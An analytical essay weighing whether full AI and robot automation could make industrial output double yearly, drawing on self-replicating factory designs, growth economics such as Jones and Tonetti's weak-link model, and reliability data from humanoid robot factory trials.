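The classic example is the three-plate method, which the English engineer Joseph Whitworth described in 1840. It produces flat metal surfaces without needing a flat surface to start from. A fitter coats one plate with a thin layer of pigment, rubs another against it to mark the high spots, and scrapes those spots away by hand. Repeating this makes the two plates fit each other, but they may still be curved, one hollow and the other bulging.

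A third plate exposes the curve. Suppose plate A is hollow by 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the middle. The fitter scrapes B to match A, so B bulges by 10, and then scrapes C to match A, so C bulges by 10 as well. Both pairs look perfect. But when the fitter puts B against C, they touch only in the middle and gape by 20 micrometres at the edges. The hidden error is now visible at twice its size. The fitter scrapes B and C to fit each other, corrects A to match, and goes round again. If a, b and c are the bulges of the three plates, a perfect fit between every pair means

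**a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0**

and the only solution is that all three are zero. (A twist shared by all the plates can survive these comparisons, so the fitter also gives one plate a quarter turn and checks again.) The scraper is a crude hand tool. The accuracy comes from the comparison, and its limit is how small a gap the fitter can detect.

Modern machine tools correct themselves in a similar way while they run. Kakinuma describes sensors that measure the moving table's actual position as well as the motor's rotation, so that the controller can correct any difference between the two. With this and other refinements, machine tools can position to less than a micrometre, compared with around ten micrometres for industrial robots.

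A simple model shows how much correction matters over many generations. Suppose each copying adds 2 micrometres of error, always in the same direction, and nobody corrects it. After 20 generations, enough for a millionfold expansion, the machines are off by 40 micrometres. Now suppose that measurement removes four-fifths of the inherited error each time. A machine with an error of 10 micrometres produces a copy with an error of 4, the next copy has an error of 2.8, and the errors settle at 2.5, so the copies are more exact than the original. Better measurement would lower the final figure.

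Errors therefore need not accumulate as long as someone keeps measuring, which takes time, instruments and skill. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *Exploring mother machines*, Robb Hudson, who heads the American arm of the machine-tool maker Mitsui Seiki, describes "painstaking preparation" of the components. Kakinuma thinks that even machine tools that can monitor their own cutting will depend on engineers' intuition. Whether AI could acquire that intuition is a separate dispute. But the proponents' input-output tables already include the cost of human inspection and ordinary breakdowns.

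Measuring a part's dimensions does not catch every fault. In his replies to readers, Marinko notes that a speck of oxide a micrometre across can start the crack that destroys a bearing. Such a bearing may have perfect dimensions, so its makers also have to control the steelmaking and test the material.

### Replicating factories on paper

A few engineers have tried to design a factory that copies itself, and their estimates are surprisingly close to those of the proponents. The best-known design comes from NASA's 1980 summer study, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982). It describes a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon and builds a copy of itself within a year. In Freitas and Zachary's (1981) version, mobile robots dig lunar soil and melt some of it into paving for the factory floor. Other sections of the factory extract the useful elements,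 turn them into parts and assemble the parts into machines.

Self-copying machinery appealed to engineers because it could grow exponentially. An earlier NASA working group had considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the group estimated that this would take 100 tons of ordinary machinery 6,000 years, and a self-copying system less than 20.

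No one has built any of this. The four-person team that designed the lunar factory formed in the third week of a ten-week study. It proposed to start with a computer and robot arms that would assemble another set from ready-made modules. The same machines would then work from smaller and smaller parts, and finally build the machines that make the parts. NASA chose not to fund even the first step. Its administrator, Robert Frosch, had said in 1979 that the technology already existed and that development might take a decade or so. His forecast was never tested because nobody funded the attempt. Freitas and Zachary themselves called the task "tremendously complicated and difficult".

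Freitas and Merkle also looked for a general relation between the size of a replicator and the time it takes to copy itself. They plotted 126 biological species together with nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals, and drew the line

**t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)**

where t is the replication time in seconds and M the mass in kilograms. A replicator sixteen times as heavy takes twice as long. Freitas and Merkle say that the large artificial designs lie close to this line, which is true on a chart covering nearly 20 orders of magnitude in size. It is less true on the scale that matters for industry, as the formula shows when applied to three of the designs.

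| Design | Mass | Designers' replication time | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's replicating space probe | 443 tons | 54 years | 15 years |
| Lackner and Wendt's small "auxons" | about 20 kg | about 5 months | 14 months |

The formula's estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of three to ten, so it cannot distinguish a doubling time of one year from one of ten. It also applies to a single unit that copies itself whole, whereas the parts of an industry multiply side by side. For an industry with ten billion tons of equipment, the formula gives a doubling time of about a thousand years, but real industry doubles in a few decades. Freitas and Merkle say it remains unclear whether the biological relation holds for machines at all.

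The engineers also suggested, without measurements, that a modern machine shop or industrial park might replicate itself in months to a year, but they did not think this would make anyone rich. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, or roughly 2 to 20 years. During that time investors would be paying skilled operators and receiving nothing, and the resulting factory might be nearly obsolete. Full automation would eliminate the operators' wages, but investors would still face the delay and the risk of obsolescence.

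*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a later design that does not rely on machines copying themselves exactly. The plan is to land 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines can make only cruder machines than themselves, and the electronics come from Earth. Each later generation makes more of its own components, until the industry can make its own chips. By then it has 156 tons of equipment, or as much as 40,000 tons if manufacturing is faster and 41 tons are sent from Earth instead of 12. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the cost of developing the technology.

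The design shows why Marinko's last few per cent matter more as an industry grows. Chips weigh almost nothing, so importing them is cheap at first. Metzger and colleagues find that within a few decades of exponential growth, even chips become too expensive to launch, so the lunar industry has to build its own chipmaking machines.

### An industry that already copies itself

Proponents can reply that industry on Earth passed this stage long ago. Every lathe, furnace and chip plant in use today was built with the products of other factories, and Cutting Tool Engineering reports that machine-tool builders use their own machines to make parts for the machines they build. Metzger and colleagues add that no business or industry is a self-replicator in the strict sense, since each relies on a network of others that expand at different times and in different places. The existing network manufactures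 every essential input except people, and full automation replaces them by assumption.

This is a good answer to the claim that industry cannot copy itself, but it does not show how easily machines could take over the work people still do in that network. In 1980 the Japanese firm FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 people supervising $70 million of output in the first year. FANUC's robot factories now run with very little supervision, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that people still have to reprogram the robots whenever the production process changes. It also says that setting up an industrial robot usually costs more than the robot itself. A mature plant making one product can spread that cost over years of output. An industry that doubles every year would have to set up as much new equipment each year as it already has.

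The existing industrial network has never had to expand as fast as a robot-driven explosion would require. It has grown by a few per cent a year, with human labour as the scarce input. Its history is therefore about as consistent with a doubling time of one year as with one of five years if labour were no longer scarce.

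## The economists' case against explosive growth

Many economists doubt that labour will soon stop being scarce, and they begin with the historical record. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without raising the rate. He thinks such inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest of them.

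Proponents answer that none of those inventions let anyone manufacture workers. That is a fair reply about how fast an economy would grow once machines do everything. The historical record is more useful for judging how long full automation would take, because people have been handing tasks to machines throughout those 150 years and still have plenty left to do.

### Output follows the slowest task

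Jones explains the steady 2 per cent by *weak links*, essential tasks that improve slowly. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and would have destroyed it even if every other part had been twice as good.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, each unit of output requires 20 tasks. Five people work on each task, and each of them can do it for one unit a day, so the economy makes five units a day. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do them in any quantity. If the 95 displaced workers stop working, output stays at five units a day, because only five people are doing the last task. If all 95 learn the last task, output rises to 100 units a day, twenty times as much.

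Binder says that a few unautomated tasks would change little, relying on the fact that twentyfold growth is about 4.3 doublings. But for output to double every year, the number of people in the last unautomated job must also double every year. A job that employed 5% of workers would employ 80% after four years. If the job takes years to learn, training limits how fast output can grow, and if only half of the displaced workers can learn it, output stops growing at about ten times its old level.

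Once everyone has moved to the last unautomated task, more robots add nothing to output. Until someone automates that task, output per worker grows only as fast as people get better at it. Jones and Tonetti assume they improve by half a per cent a year, which would double output per worker every 140 years.

Binder expects AI to have worked out the remaining tasks by the time industry has grown twentyfold. If half of output is saved, his transition estimates put the first two doublings at 6.6 years. At roughly two years for each further doubling, twentyfold growth would take about eleven years. He is therefore predicting that AI able to do 95 per cent of the work would master the other 5 per cent within about a decade. That seems plausible, but it is a forecast about AI and does not come from the input-output tables.

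### How far one task can make up for another

The example assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little of another. In real production it can to some extent, and economists measure how easily with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is zero, the tasks are strict complements, as in the example. When σ is one or more, unlimited amounts of one task are enough to make output unlimited.

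In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if machines do some group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

**(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))**

The table applies this formula to software, at 2 per cent of GDP, and to all cognitive work, estimated at half of labour's income, or a third of GDP.

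| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The formula gives a gain of 19 per cent for replacing a third of all economic inputs, and would give 35 per cent for replacing half. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, instead describes the 19 per cent as the gain from replacing half.

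More importantly, "nothing else changes" assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards, like the 95 workers who went home. If they all took physical jobs, and equipment doubled to match, output would double again, to about 2.4 times its present level. That is much larger than a 19 per cent gain, though still nothing like an explosion.

The result also depends heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Recent estimates of how easily capital replaces labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because the estimates also reflect firms switching whole tasks from people to machines. They also cite the share of income that goes to computers, which rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If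 computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

This is decent evidence about machines that do only some tasks, but much weaker evidence about robots that could do any job. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task once machines can do it, and σ limits growth only while some tasks still need people.

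### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti's main contribution is to measure how much automation has mattered so far. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself therefore gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. This gives a simple sum:

**productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead**

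Productivity growth here is the growth in output that extra labour and equipment don't explain. The baseline is mostly the rate at which people get better at their tasks, and the lead is how much faster machines improve than people. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital earned 35 per cent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1 per cent a year and a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points a year. By their estimate, nearly all the growth came from machines improving at tasks that people used to do.

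The lead is at least 3 points in every industry they examine. They reported at least 5 in their January 2026 version and warn in both versions that the numbers may change.

They estimate that the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth if no further tasks had passed to machines after 1950, even as machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Improving a loom does little good if people still have to do everything else by hand. This result supports the weak-link view of partial automation, but it also fits the proponents' claim that automating everything would have a different effect.

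These results depend on how many tasks were automated in each decade, a figure no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks of each industry and judge when machines took them over. It put the automated share of tasks in private business at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In January the two economists called this step the "key 'weak link'" in their results, and their own check supports that description. If they assume automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they leave the result of the 1950 freeze blank. The direction of their argument is plausible without ChatGPT's estimates, but the size of the effects is not well established.

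The estimate of 81 per cent also changes the twentyfold example. If machines already do 81 tasks in 100, people do 19. Automating all but five would let the workforce concentrate on five tasks instead of 19. If tasks are strict complements, that would multiply output by 3.8, not 20. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formulas give a gain of about 8.5 times from today, or about three doublings. Binder's "one task in 20" allows twentyfold growth only if it means one-twentieth of the work that people do now.

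### A slow acceleration, and a faster one

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some in research, so ideas come faster. This speeds up growth, but the tasks still left to people hold it back for a long time.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, output in the January version is 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13 per cent. The paths look almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 per cent to people for ever.

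In the long run they differ enormously, and the model is a poor guide to which one to expect. In the middle case, where the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is

**g = Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)**

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 per cent, and Φ is the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation. The March estimate of Φ is 0.95, which gives eventual growth of 19 per cent a year. At 0.90 it would be 9 per cent, and above 1 growth explodes. The January figures put Φ above 1. So two versions of the same paper, ten weeks apart, disagree about whether growth eventually explodes, while differing only slightly about 2060.

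In Jones and Tonetti's faster case, AI is a break with the past. Machines throughout the economy pull ahead of people by 9.5 percentage points a year, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing an economy, but it does show how sharply growth has accelerated. Jones's slides from May 2026 include a similar case called "Moore's Law Everywhere", and he concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

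Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of Jones's talks, puts annual growth in that case at 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. At 13 per cent the economy would double in a little over five years, and at 30 per cent in under three. Both are slower than Binder's one-year doubling, but either could be called an industrial explosion as reasonably as ordinary growth.

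### Does the model deny the premise?

Binder's charge that forecasts of slow growth are really forecasts that full automation won't happen fits the most cautious estimate well. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Binder objects that Acemoglu's analysis essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. If so, the estimate may reasonably describe what those systems could do for the economy, but it has almost no bearing on how fast robots could build factories. The gap between the two results also shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each.

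Jones and Tonetti are harder to dismiss in this way, because full automation is one of the cases in their model. When machines can do every task, output becomes proportional to capital and growth explodes, much as proponents say. What they dispute is the date. At the average pace since 1950, machines take over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Getting from 19 tasks in 100 to five would take nearly 80 years at that pace, and still more than 30 at the computer industry's 4.2 per cent. (In the model the pace picks up, so the wait is shorter.)

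Binder is right that the argument is about technology, but the model is consistent with the premise. In the model, the last tasks are automated late because they always have been. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest for machines. Jones and Tonetti cite *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Brooks's doubts about robot hands are an example.

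The weakness of these arguments is that they all extrapolate from past automation. A spinning machine didn't help automate bookkeeping, but an AI that can learn any job from instructions and practice might take over the last hundred tasks about as quickly as the first hundred. Economists can't determine from the data since 1950 whether such an AI is coming, and proponents of explosive growth have no data on this either.

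Jones and Tonetti also assume that investment stays at 20 per cent of output. They start with capital worth 2.5 years of output and let 5 per cent of it wear out each year, so the growth formula gives 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. Reinvesting all output would give 1 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 35 per cent, and a doubling time of two years. This assumes that full automation leaves the ratio of output to capital unchanged, which requires cheap robots, as Binder also assumes. If so, the economists' own figures for capital and wear allow growth close to the speed proponents predict. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much people would choose to reinvest.

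Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mostly because of different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of different beliefs about how quickly AI will progress. This counts against the idea that sceptics just expect weak AI. It does not quite refute Binder, since "highly capable" AI may still be unable to do every task in production, and a forecaster could expect very capable software but clumsy robots. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links.

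### Cost disease, and growth without the babysitters

When some industries become more productive and others do not, the less productive ones take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol. A barber cuts hair about as fast as barbers did a century ago, but he has to earn something like a modern wage, so haircuts have become expensive compared with televisions.

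Suppose a household spends half its income on goods and half on personal care, and always wants the two in the same proportion. If goods become 100 times cheaper, they take up about 1 per cent of its spending, and it can afford roughly twice as much of both. Even if goods were free, it could afford only exactly twice as much, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first 100-fold fall in price. After that, the household gets richer only as fast as care gets cheaper.

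Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this thinking to AI in 2019. According to Jones and Tonetti, the three economists treated AI as further automation and stressed that the remaining bottlenecks could hold back growth, but also noted that growth could explode if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the search for ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's version, if some tasks always require humans, the economy ends up with cost disease however good its machines become.

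Binder accepts that human services would become expensive, but he replies that industry does not need them, so physical output can double whether or not AI replaces doctors, lawyers and babysitters. The two sides are partly measuring different things. GDP counts each kind of output at its price, so a thousandfold increase in steel may barely raise GDP once steel is nearly free, whereas Binder measures tonnes and kilowatt-hours. GDP is probably the better guide to living standards, but Binder's measures are more useful for estimating how many drones a country could build.

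An economic theory of self-replicating robots supports him on the narrower point. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, model an economy in which machines and robots produce everything, including more robots, with or without human help. Growth continues indefinitely, even without new technology, if enough households are patient savers and robot production meets a "self-replication" condition, which requires it to become fully automated once machines are cheap enough compared with the labour they replace. They add in a footnote that the condition need only hold for one capital good in an essential sector and the robots used directly or indirectly to make it.

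They also distinguish between the work robots can do and the work it is profitable to give them. A robot may be able to do a whole job alone, yet the first hour of human help may add so much that firms always hire someone, whatever the wage. If robot production were like that, the supply of people would still limit it. Full automation in the proponents' sense therefore requires robots to do each task well enough that it is not worth waiting for people to help.

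The question is then which of the hard-to-automate tasks are needed to make machines. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades are sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. The dementia care, teaching and sport have nothing to do with making steel. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives a similar list: poaching eggs, cutting hair and soothing toddlers. It also cites William Nordhaus's tests of whether the economy is approaching a singularity, which suggest that most of the conditions are far from being met. But an economy could be fairly close to automating machine shops even if it were very far from automating the care of toddlers.

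The general claim that services don't matter is too strong, because industry itself buys services such as wiring and deal-making. Construction is almost a fifth of Binder's fastest-growing economy, and factories buy a good deal of office work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, operating inputs such as advertising, property and computer services take up about 45 per cent of a data centre's revenue, and Binder assumes that the industries supplying them are automated as well. Industry might manage with less advertising, but if people still have to provide an essential service, the twentyfold arithmetic applies to it.

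### Slow adoption

Even a machine that can do a job takes time to spread. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. Economic history supports them. Kishtainy cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power brought its gains only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US government's 2005 desert race.

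Crafts's explanation would also fit a fast explosion, because a small sector can grow quickly for years with little effect on the growth statistics. If an automated sector starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, it reaches only 3 per cent after five years, but after ten it is as large as the rest of the economy.

Binder replies to the diffusion argument that slow adoption would delay the explosion but not reduce its eventual growth rate. In the simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, investing less at the start shifts the whole path later, but the automated sector still settles at the same growth rate. Binder adds that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of slow adoption matter little by comparison. If one country or American state bans the robots, he expects another to build them and grow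 rich.

The answer works only for delays that happen once, such as investors' initial caution or the first round of legislation. If each new factory needs its own permits, grid connection and period of adjustment, the waiting time acts as a lag in the growth formula and lowers the growth rate for as long as it persists.

Binder thinks that AI workers would spread more like skilled immigrants, who arrive ready to work, than like cars or railways. He says this is especially true of software, and for software the claim seems right, since a firm can take on a thousand copies of a program in an afternoon. But a robot has to be built, delivered and fitted into the work around it.

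## Robot breakdowns and the share of time a fleet works

A robot's output depends on how much of the time it works. Binder's payback calculation allows for no stoppages. In his growth model, a robot replaces about four employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, which leaves less than a tenth of the year for repairs, charging and other stoppages.

Engineers describe breakdowns with two averages. The *mean time between failures* (MTBF) is how long a machine works before it fails, and the *mean time to repair* (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of action. Together they give its *availability*, the share of scheduled time in which it can work:

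**availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)**

A robot that works 200 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 95 per cent of the time (200 ÷ 210). If it is meant to work around the clock, it fails about 42 times a year and is out of action for about 17 days. Time spent waiting for parts also counts as repair time, so if each repair is delayed 40 hours by a missing part, availability falls to 80 per cent (200 ÷ 250), even though the robot still works 200 hours between failures.

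A robot that fails every 20 hours and takes one hour to repair is available 95 per cent of the time, but it fails more than 400 times a year. A robot that fails less often but takes proportionately longer to repair has the same availability. If each robot works alone, both lose the same amount of working time, but in a production line the two patterns of failure need different remedies.

### Why a line stops more often than its machines

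Suppose a line has 20 stations, each available 98 per cent of the time, and parts pass directly from one to the next, so the whole line stops if one station does. If the stations fail independently, all 20 are working only 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20). The figure is 71 per cent if a station cannot fail while the line is stopped. A line of 20 robots with the 95 per cent availability of the earlier example would run only 38 per cent of the time.

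Factories can recover most of this loss. One remedy is a *buffer*, a stock of half-finished parts between two stations. While the first station is under repair, the second can keep working from the stock. Another remedy is to install two machines in parallel, so that one can keep running when the other fails.

| Arrangement of 20 stations, each available 98% of the time | Share of time the line produces |
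|---|---|
| No buffers | 67% |
| One unlimited buffer, halfway along | 82% |
| Three unlimited buffers, evenly spaced | 90% |
| Unlimited buffers between all stations | 98% |
| No buffers, but two machines at every station, each able to do all the work | 99% |

Real buffers are limited in size. If a line makes one part a minute, a stock of 60 parts covers an hour's stoppage, but a ten-hour repair would need 600. Buffers therefore work best against short stoppages, even frequent ones.

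When repairs take a long time, it makes more sense to keep spare robots. Suppose a crew can replace a failed robot in 15 minutes and repair it elsewhere. With a mean time between failures of 200 hours, each station is then available 99.9 per cent of the time, and the line of 20 runs about 98 per cent of the time as long as a spare is ready. On average one robot is under repair at any moment, and about 2 per cent of the time there are four or more. Three spares would keep the line running about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without them. Large fleets need proportionally fewer spares because chance variations even out. A fleet of 2,000 needs about 120 spares for the same protection, which is 6 per cent of the fleet instead of 15.

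According to BMW Group's *smart maintenance using artificial intelligence*, any technical fault in the conveyors can stop an assembly line. BMW's Regensburg car plant therefore already monitors its conveyors for early signs of trouble, so that it can take suspect parts off the line and repair them elsewhere.

*BMW Spartanburg Plant Sets Global Benchmark with World‑Class OEE*, an article from about 2007 reposted by MfgRobots, describes BMW's heavily automated plant in South Carolina, where robot arms weld car bodies. The plant aimed for more than 90 per cent *overall equipment effectiveness*, which is availability multiplied by relative speed and by the share of good parts. Its managers said they had exceeded this target, which would mean that availability was also above 90 per cent. The figure may be flattering, because the article is full of praise for the plant and quotes staff who could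 not remember any downtime in 2006. The figure also covers scheduled hours, with human technicians on hand. Even so, it suggests that a line with many robots need not stop a third of the time.

### What humanoids in factories have shown

Humanoids are harder to keep running than arms bolted to the floor because they have to balance, carry their own batteries and use delicate hands. Most published reliability figures come from the manufacturers and measure task errors, not breakdowns. A robot that drops a part still works and may only need another try or a person to clear up, while a failed wrist motor takes the robot out of service until someone repairs it.

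Xiaomi tests its humanoid robots in its own car factory. In March 2026 they loaded nuts for three hours with a success rate of 90.2 per cent. By July, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), the company was claiming 98 per cent, against about 99 for people. At one cycle every 76 seconds, a robot would make about eight errors in an eight-hour shift, and a person about four. In November, *Гуманоидные роботы Xiaomi уже работают по 8 часов на заводе* (2026) reported Xiaomi's announcement that a robot had completed an eight-hour shift on a different job, sorting console panels.

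The working time lost to an hourly error depends on how quickly work resumes. If the robot needs two minutes of help each time, it still works 97 per cent of the time. A line of 20 such robots with no parts stocked between stations would run only 53 per cent of the time, but a stock of two or three parts between stations would absorb most of these stoppages. Chip.pl notes that the number of interventions at Xiaomi, the time taken to clear an error and the need for servicing are unknown.

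The Shanghai manufacturer AgiBot claims much better results over short periods. Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع* describes a group of robots that worked for 64 hours over six days in a Nanchang factory and completed more than 60,000 tasks with 99.99 per cent success, or about six errors. IIoT World reports a 99.9 per cent success rate for a 140-hour run in an electronics factory. AgiBot broadcast the Nanchang run live to show that humanoids are ready for commercial use, so it had good reason to pick tasks the robots do well.

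Large operations need robots that rarely fail. In May 2026 Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics told a conference that a one-in-a-million error happens every day in a warehouse that ships a million items a day. 머니투데이's *로봇 춤 넘어 진짜 '공장 직원' 됐다…현장서 본 패러다임 대전환* (2026) reported that he also called a 90 per cent success rate meaningless for anyone deploying hundreds of robots, who would need more than 99 per cent.

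Makers say less about hardware failures. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the American manufacturer Figure, is one of the more detailed accounts. It covers the 11 months that the company's second-generation humanoid spent at the Spartanburg plant. The robot loaded sheet metal for the welding arms in ten-hour weekday shifts and ran for more than 1,250 hours. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and says that the forearm failed most. Designers had to fit three directions of movement and a circuit board that passed signals to the wrist motors into a small space that was hard to cool. They removed that board and the moving cables from the next model, Figure 03.

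Figure does not say how many failures there were. Five in 1,250 hours would mean a mean time between failures of 250 hours, while a single failure would suggest more than 1,000. Figure's targets were to place more than 99 per cent of loads correctly and to need no human interventions in a shift, but Assembly Magazine points out that the company published no data on how well the robots met them. Some coverage nevertheless treats the targets as results, including Леви's *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*. Леви also notes that Xiaomi does not disclose how long its own robots run without failing. Meeting both of Figure's targets would be harder than it sounds. A ten-hour shift has time for almost 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would still have to correct about four bad loads without human help.

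Figure's totals also imply that the robot ran for much longer than its output required. It loaded about 90,000 parts, three to a cycle, which makes 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours of work at the required pace. The other 550 or so of its 1,250 hours may have gone to waiting for the line, working slowly in the early months or recovering from errors. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, a BMW vice president calls the pilot successful and says the plant will use Figure 03 to sort parts into sequence. BMW's decision to continue is better evidence than Figure's own praise, though it does not provide a failure rate.

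Figure ran its later endurance tests at its own facilities. In May 2026 a team of Figure 03 robots sorted packages for more than 64 hours, taking turns at the conveyor. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* mentions no reported failures in almost 40 hours. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* describes dropped bags and misjudged grips, which are task errors. If four robots shared the work equally, each worked for about 16 hours.

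Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that Figure's chief executive announced in October that a robot had walked on a treadmill for nine days while connected to a power cable. The test was meant to find faults that short demonstrations do not reveal. Even a robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of only 200 hours would complete a nine-day walk about one time in three.

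The Robot Report cites Agility Robotics' claim that its Digit humanoids have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. If they failed 65 times in that period, their mean time between failures (MTBF) would be about 1,000 hours; if they failed 650 times, it would be about 100. Agility has a reason to impress investors as well as customers, because it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*).

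In China, about a dozen Kuavo robots made by Leju have spent a year handling parts at ZhaoFeng, a manufacturer of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate of over 98 per cent and a running time of about 1,000 hours. That is 11 per cent of the year if the figure is for each robot, and less than 1 per cent on average if it is the total for all of them. Their mean time between failures reportedly meets the required standard, but a standard for robots that run so little may not be demanding.

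### Charging and speed

Even a robot that never breaks down has to stop to charge. According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, Digit 4 works two hours for every hour of charging, so it takes three robots to keep two at work. The Robot Report lists Digit 4's operating time as 16 hours, which matches that ratio over a full day. Agility says Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, allowing it to work more than 20 hours a day. If that is right, charging alone uses up the time that Binder's growth model allows for stoppages of every kind.

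Speed is currently a larger problem. The Kuavo robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as human workers, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

AgiBot has proposed a measure that accounts for both. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes it as the number of active robots, multiplied by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that work 20 hours a day at 40 per cent of a person's speed would do 80 hours of useful work, the same as ten people on an eight-hour shift. In Binder's model, ten robots replace about 40 people.

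Full automation assumes much better robots than these, so the present figures are weak evidence of how fast or skilful robots could become. They are more relevant to hardware. A more intelligent AI may stop a robot from dropping parts, but it can only deal with an overheated forearm by using it more gently or designing a better one.

### Stopped robots and stopped plants

How much breakdowns slow growth depends mainly on whether the factory stops when a robot does. If another robot takes over, the economy needs more robots, but these are a small part of the capital in Binder's calculation. With plants running emergency hours, his doubling time is 9.8 months if labour is free, 10.5 months at his central cost of robots and computing, and 18 months at ten times that cost. The doubling time therefore rises almost linearly, by a little over three weeks for each further multiple of the central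 cost.

If robots work only half the time, the economy needs twice as many, and the doubling time rises to about 11.4 months. This figure overstates the effect, because Binder's tenfold case also multiplies the cost of computing, and a broken robot needs no computing.

If the plant stops along with its robots, every machine in it produces half as much. Growth then falls by more than half, from 0.79 a year to less than 0.40, because wear continues.

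| Share of the assumed time that robots work | Doubling time if other robots take over | Doubling time if plants stop too |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 75% | 10.8 months | over 14 months |
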